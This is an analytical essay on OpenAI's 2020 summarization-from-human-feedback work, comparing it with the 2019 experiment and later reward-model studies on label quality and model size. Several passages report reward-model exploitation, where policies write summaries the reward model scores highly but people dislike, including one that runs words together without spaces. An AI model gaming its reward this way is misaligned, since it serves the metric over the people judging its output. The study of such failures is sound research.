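*Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes the second attempt, by Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang and seven colleagues. Six of the nine had worked on the 2019 experiment. They again trained a reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, then trained a policy with PPO and a KL penalty. They thought the first attempt had gone wrong because the labelers judged something other than the quality the researchers wanted.

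The researchers therefore worked much more closely with the people they hired. New labelers went through paid training, where they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers preferred and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and fired the weakest workers. Before labelers saw a post, they had to write down what they understood each summary to mean. This was meant to expose ambiguities, but it probably also discouraged the old shortcut of looking for copied sentences, since labelers hadn't seen the post yet.

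### What changed at the same time

| | 2019 experiment | 2020 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 774 million | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point of the main policies | original GPT-2 | model trained on reference summaries |
| Label collection | mostly during training | large batches between training runs |
| Labelers' task | pick the best of four | compare two on a nine-point scale |
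| Length of summaries | 55 to 75 tokens | up to 48 tokens |
| Prediction of future reward | part of the policy network | separate network |
| Comparisons | up to 60,000 | about 65,000 |

Only the number of comparisons stayed roughly the same. Stiennon and colleagues reported no policy trained by reinforcement learning that combined the new labels with a model of the old size, although they used a 750-million-parameter model to write some of the first summaries for the labelers.

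The different starting point matters especially for copying. In 2019, the combined model also learned from reference summaries first, and it copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit, even though it then learned from labelers who liked copying. A policy that starts this way may copy little regardless of label quality.

OpenAI had little reason to separate the effects of better labels and larger models, because it wanted a method that worked. In 2022 it used much the same method to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions.

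### Whether the labels really improved

In the 2020 experiment, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. These rates look far higher than those of 2019, partly because the 2020 comparisons had two options instead of four, which makes chance agreement more likely. After correcting for chance, agreement between labelers and researchers on Reddit summaries still rose from 0.17 to 0.54, while agreement between researchers went from 0.48 to 0.46.

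The researchers found the task about as hard as before, so the improvement probably came from the labelers. The comparison is imperfect because the summaries came from a better model and the 2020 figures leave out cases where someone was indifferent.

The results for lead-3 also suggest that better labeling mattered. In 2019, labelers preferred it to the reference summaries on 97% of Reddit posts. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying baselines did poorly on Reddit. A larger model can't explain the change, because neither kind of summary comes from a language model. But the researchers had also removed references shorter than 24 tokens, the shortest of which were usually poor, so better references rather than better labelers may explain part of the reversal.

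On news articles, the new labelers still preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries, giving them average scores of 6.23 and 5.54 out of 7. The researchers mostly agreed with the labelers' explanations. In 20 of 143 comparisons, lead-3 won by at least three points. Thirteen of the losing references left out a key point, often because the news site had written them for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten contained information that was not in the article. Lead-3 was also about 50% longer than the references, but its estimated score at equal length was still slightly higher than theirs, at 5.68.

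This weakens the 2019 diagnosis for news. Ziegler and colleagues considered the references accurate and blamed their labelers for taking shortcuts, but some labelers may have noticed that the references were bad.

Cleaner data did not always help either. When Stiennon and colleagues removed the labels in which people had little confidence, the reward model became less accurate. Leaving out the workers who agreed least with the others also did not help. Weak labels evidently still contained useful information. But these tests are weak evidence about the much lower agreement of 2019, because the researchers had already trained their labelers and dismissed the worst.

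### What the new summaries were like

People preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the references about 70% of the time, and the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries 61% of the time. A 13-billion-parameter supervised model, trained only to imitate the references, reached 43%. Training on human comparisons therefore helped more than a tenfold increase in model size, at least when the comparisons were good.

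Length explains part of the policies' success. They had learned to write close to the 48-token limit, which let them include more of the post. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a model that predicted each human choice from the two summaries' sources and the ratio of their lengths. With the lengths set equal, the larger policy's win rate fell by about five points, to roughly 65%.

They also checked for copying by measuring what share of the neighboring word pairs in a summary appeared in the source in the same order. This measure also counts short copied phrases, so its percentages are not comparable with the 2019 figures, which are shares of whole sentences copied.

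| Overlap with the source | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, before human feedback | 49.0% | 48.9% |
| Reddit, after human feedback | 53.3% | 46.0% |
| News, before human feedback | 59.5% | 56.9% |
| News, after human feedback | 64.8% | 51.2% |

Both models learned from the same labels, but training on human feedback made the smaller model copy more and the larger one copy less. This is the closest the 2020 experiment came to testing whether copying depends on size. The evidence is weak because the table covers only one policy of each size, and the larger policy also had a larger reward model. Each model's copying changed in the same direction on both kinds of text, which makes chance a little less likely as an explanation, though both rows come from the same two policies.

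Labelers' preference for copying also weakened as the summaries improved. When they compared two summaries by the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers chose the one that copied more 58% of the time, and researchers chose it 62% of the time. For summaries by the larger policy trained on human feedback, the labelers' rate was 53%, close to chance. This is what the 2019 accuracy explanation would predict for a model that makes fewer false statements. A larger model may therefore have reduced the preference for copying by giving labelers fewer reasons to distrust paraphrases, which makes the effects of better labels and model size even harder to separate.

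### Varying one factor at a time

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* includes one experiment that separates the effect of model size from that of the number of labels. The researchers trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on new human choices by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

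Going from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters takes about three doublings, which would add 5.6 points. At 1.1 points per doubling of the number of labels, a small group would need more than 30 times as many labels to match that gain. This rough extrapolation suggests that a larger model would have helped in 2019 even without better labels.

However, the experiment doesn't vary label quality, the factor Ziegler and colleagues had blamed. The closest thing to a test of quality is a check of the labels themselves, in which taking the most popular answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually collected only one label per comparison, to cover more comparisons.

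The larger reward model was better at detecting some flaws in summaries but worse at detecting others. The researchers tested the models on pairs in which one summary was deliberately worse. For posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, the 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the reference summary with a pointless "What should I do?" added at the end about two thirds of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only a quarter of the time. But given a post's title and the same title repeated twice, the smaller model correctly preferred the single title in 85% of cases and the larger one in only 58%.

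Good labels didn't prevent reward-model exploitation either. The researchers trained several policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty. As the penalty weakened, people at first liked the summaries better, but eventually the reward model gave its highest scores to summaries that people liked less.

All this was well beyond modest compute. Reinforcement learning for the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days, or 40 days on eight GPUs. If training time grew in proportion to model size, the smaller policy took about eight days on eight GPUs, which is near the limit of modest compute. Pretraining the larger model on 200 to 300 billion tokens would have taken more than a year on eight V100s, by the same rule of thumb as for GPT-2. The labels took thousands of hours of work, or tens of thousands of dollars at $10 an hour.

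### The same labels on open models

OpenAI released the comparisons, so outsiders could vary the size of the model without hiring labelers. Researchers at Hugging Face and elsewhere did this in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a sequel to the 2023 reproduction of the GPT-2 experiment. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They ran every size with four random seeds, on machines with eight H100 GPUs.

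| Parameters | Reward model's accuracy on human choices | Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | about 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 73% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 77% |

The larger policies also produced better summaries. GPT-3.5, which stood in for human judges, chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries over the references almost 80% of the time. The two larger sizes beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. Some of the gain may again be due to length, since GPT-3.5 chose the policies' summaries more often as they got longer.

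At the smallest size, two of the four runs went wrong. The policies moved about 50 and 85 nats from their starting model, whereas OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter policy moved only 18. They learned to run words together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The reward model gave such text high scores, but GPT-3.5 chose it over the references less than 20% of the time.

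This was another case of reward-model exploitation, even though the same labels had worked for OpenAI. The most likely cause is a poor reward model. The 1-billion-parameter reward model was right 50.8% of the time on one batch of human choices, no better than chance. Size alone cannot explain the failure, because the other two runs did not fail this way and OpenAI had trained an only slightly larger model without a collapse. Huang and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every model size, while OpenAI had chosen a rate for each.

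The reproduction holds the labels fixed, so it is better evidence about the effect of model size than a comparison of the 2019 and 2020 results. But it scales the policy and the reward model together, so we can't tell from it which of them needed to be larger.

### Later studies that separate the two networks

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compared reward models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters by using each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with the same method. The policy trained with the smallest reward model raised its score mainly by writing longer answers, while the one trained with the largest gave better answers whose length stayed much more stable. At least some of the benefit of size therefore seems to come from the reward model.

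A study with smaller models reached a similar result for stories. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained judges of five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the same set of about 22,000 labeled pairs. Each judge read two stories and wrote which was better, instead of giving each a score. The same 32-billion-parameter model, trained on Reddit votes, provided the labels and measured the final results. Among judges that gave only a verdict, larger ones trained better policies, even when the judge was bigger than the 4-billion-parameter policy.

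The same study suggests that a more accurate judge does not always train a better policy. Judges that wrote out their reasoning first were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings they trained worse policies than judges that gave only a verdict. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Stiennon and colleagues' gain of 1.8 points per doubling also measures accuracy on a fixed set, and a policy trained against the more accurate model need not improve as much.

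Larger reward models aren't reliably more accurate either. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that some ordinary reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat larger models from the same families, with 20 or 27 billion. Reward models trained to reason before judging, however, improved steadily from 7 billion to 32 billion. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) found that larger policies gained less from human feedback, as Gao and colleagues had also seen.

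Other researchers have kept the model size fixed and changed the labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that 12 million additional comparisons did not improve a reward model until the researchers checked and filtered them. After filtering, more data steadily improved the model, and about 290,000 comparisons, or 1.8% of the full set, were enough to beat the best earlier reward models. This supports Ziegler and colleagues' diagnosis much more strongly than the 2020 attempts at filtering do, probably because the data was much worse before filtering.

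Random mistakes seem to do less damage. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reward model lost accuracy only gradually as researchers replaced more of its labels with random ones, and the drop was still moderate when half the labels were random. Accuracy fell more on reasoning and difficult conversations than on safety, where the right answer is presumably more obvious.

But the labelers of 2019 shared a preference for copied sentences, and experiments with random labels don't test the effect of a shared preference.

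### Better results and lessons learned

Researchers can learn what is wrong with their method from a small model, even if it does the task badly. Most of the evidence for larger models concerns how well they do the task. It shows that OpenAI needed larger models to get the best summaries, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI needed them to find out that its labels were bad.

If each doubling of model size added the average 1.8 points of accuracy, the 160-million-parameter reward model was about ten points less accurate than the 6.7-billion-parameter one, which agreed with labelers on about 71% of comparisons between supervised summaries. An accuracy of about 61% makes for a poor reward. But over 1,000 comparisons it is easy to distinguish from guessing, so the smaller model would still show that the labels contain a preference a network can learn.

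Some lessons are easier to learn from a weaker model. Anyone who had trained only the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia might have concluded that the method was safe with these labels, but half the runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, which was still larger than the 2019 GPT-2, showed how it could fail. Bad labels can also harm far smaller networks. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network with four layers of 64 units that learned an artificial mathematical function and had no knowledge of language. It made worse choices as the researchers made its training comparisons more ambiguous.

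The overlap figures from 2020 suggest that this argument has limits. Human feedback appeared to increase copying in the 1.3-billion-parameter model but reduce it in the larger one. If the difference is real, a result can be correct for a small model and still be wrong for a larger one.

### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would repeat the original copying task with all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Labelers would follow the 2019 instructions and compare summaries from every size, so that all the reward models learned from the same labels. Every policy would start from the original GPT-2, because training on reference summaries itself reduces copying. A second group of labelers, trained and supervised as in 2020, would then judge the same summaries, and researchers would train new policies on their choices.

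If the old labels led to copying at every size and the new ones did not, label quality would be the cause, and a small group could have found this with the smallest model. If copying appeared only in models with at least 774 million parameters, a group with a smaller model would have missed it. If the new labels helped only the larger models, OpenAI would have needed both changes to get good summaries.

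With three runs for each combination, the experiment would need 24 policies. The compute would cost about $2,000 to $40,000 at present-day prices, depending on the program's efficiency. Two sets of 60,000 labels would cost about $40,000 in wages, at two minutes per label and $10 an hour. Supervising the second group would add to that. To test what a small group could have learned, the researchers could finish the 124-million-parameter runs first and publish a prediction for the larger models before training them.
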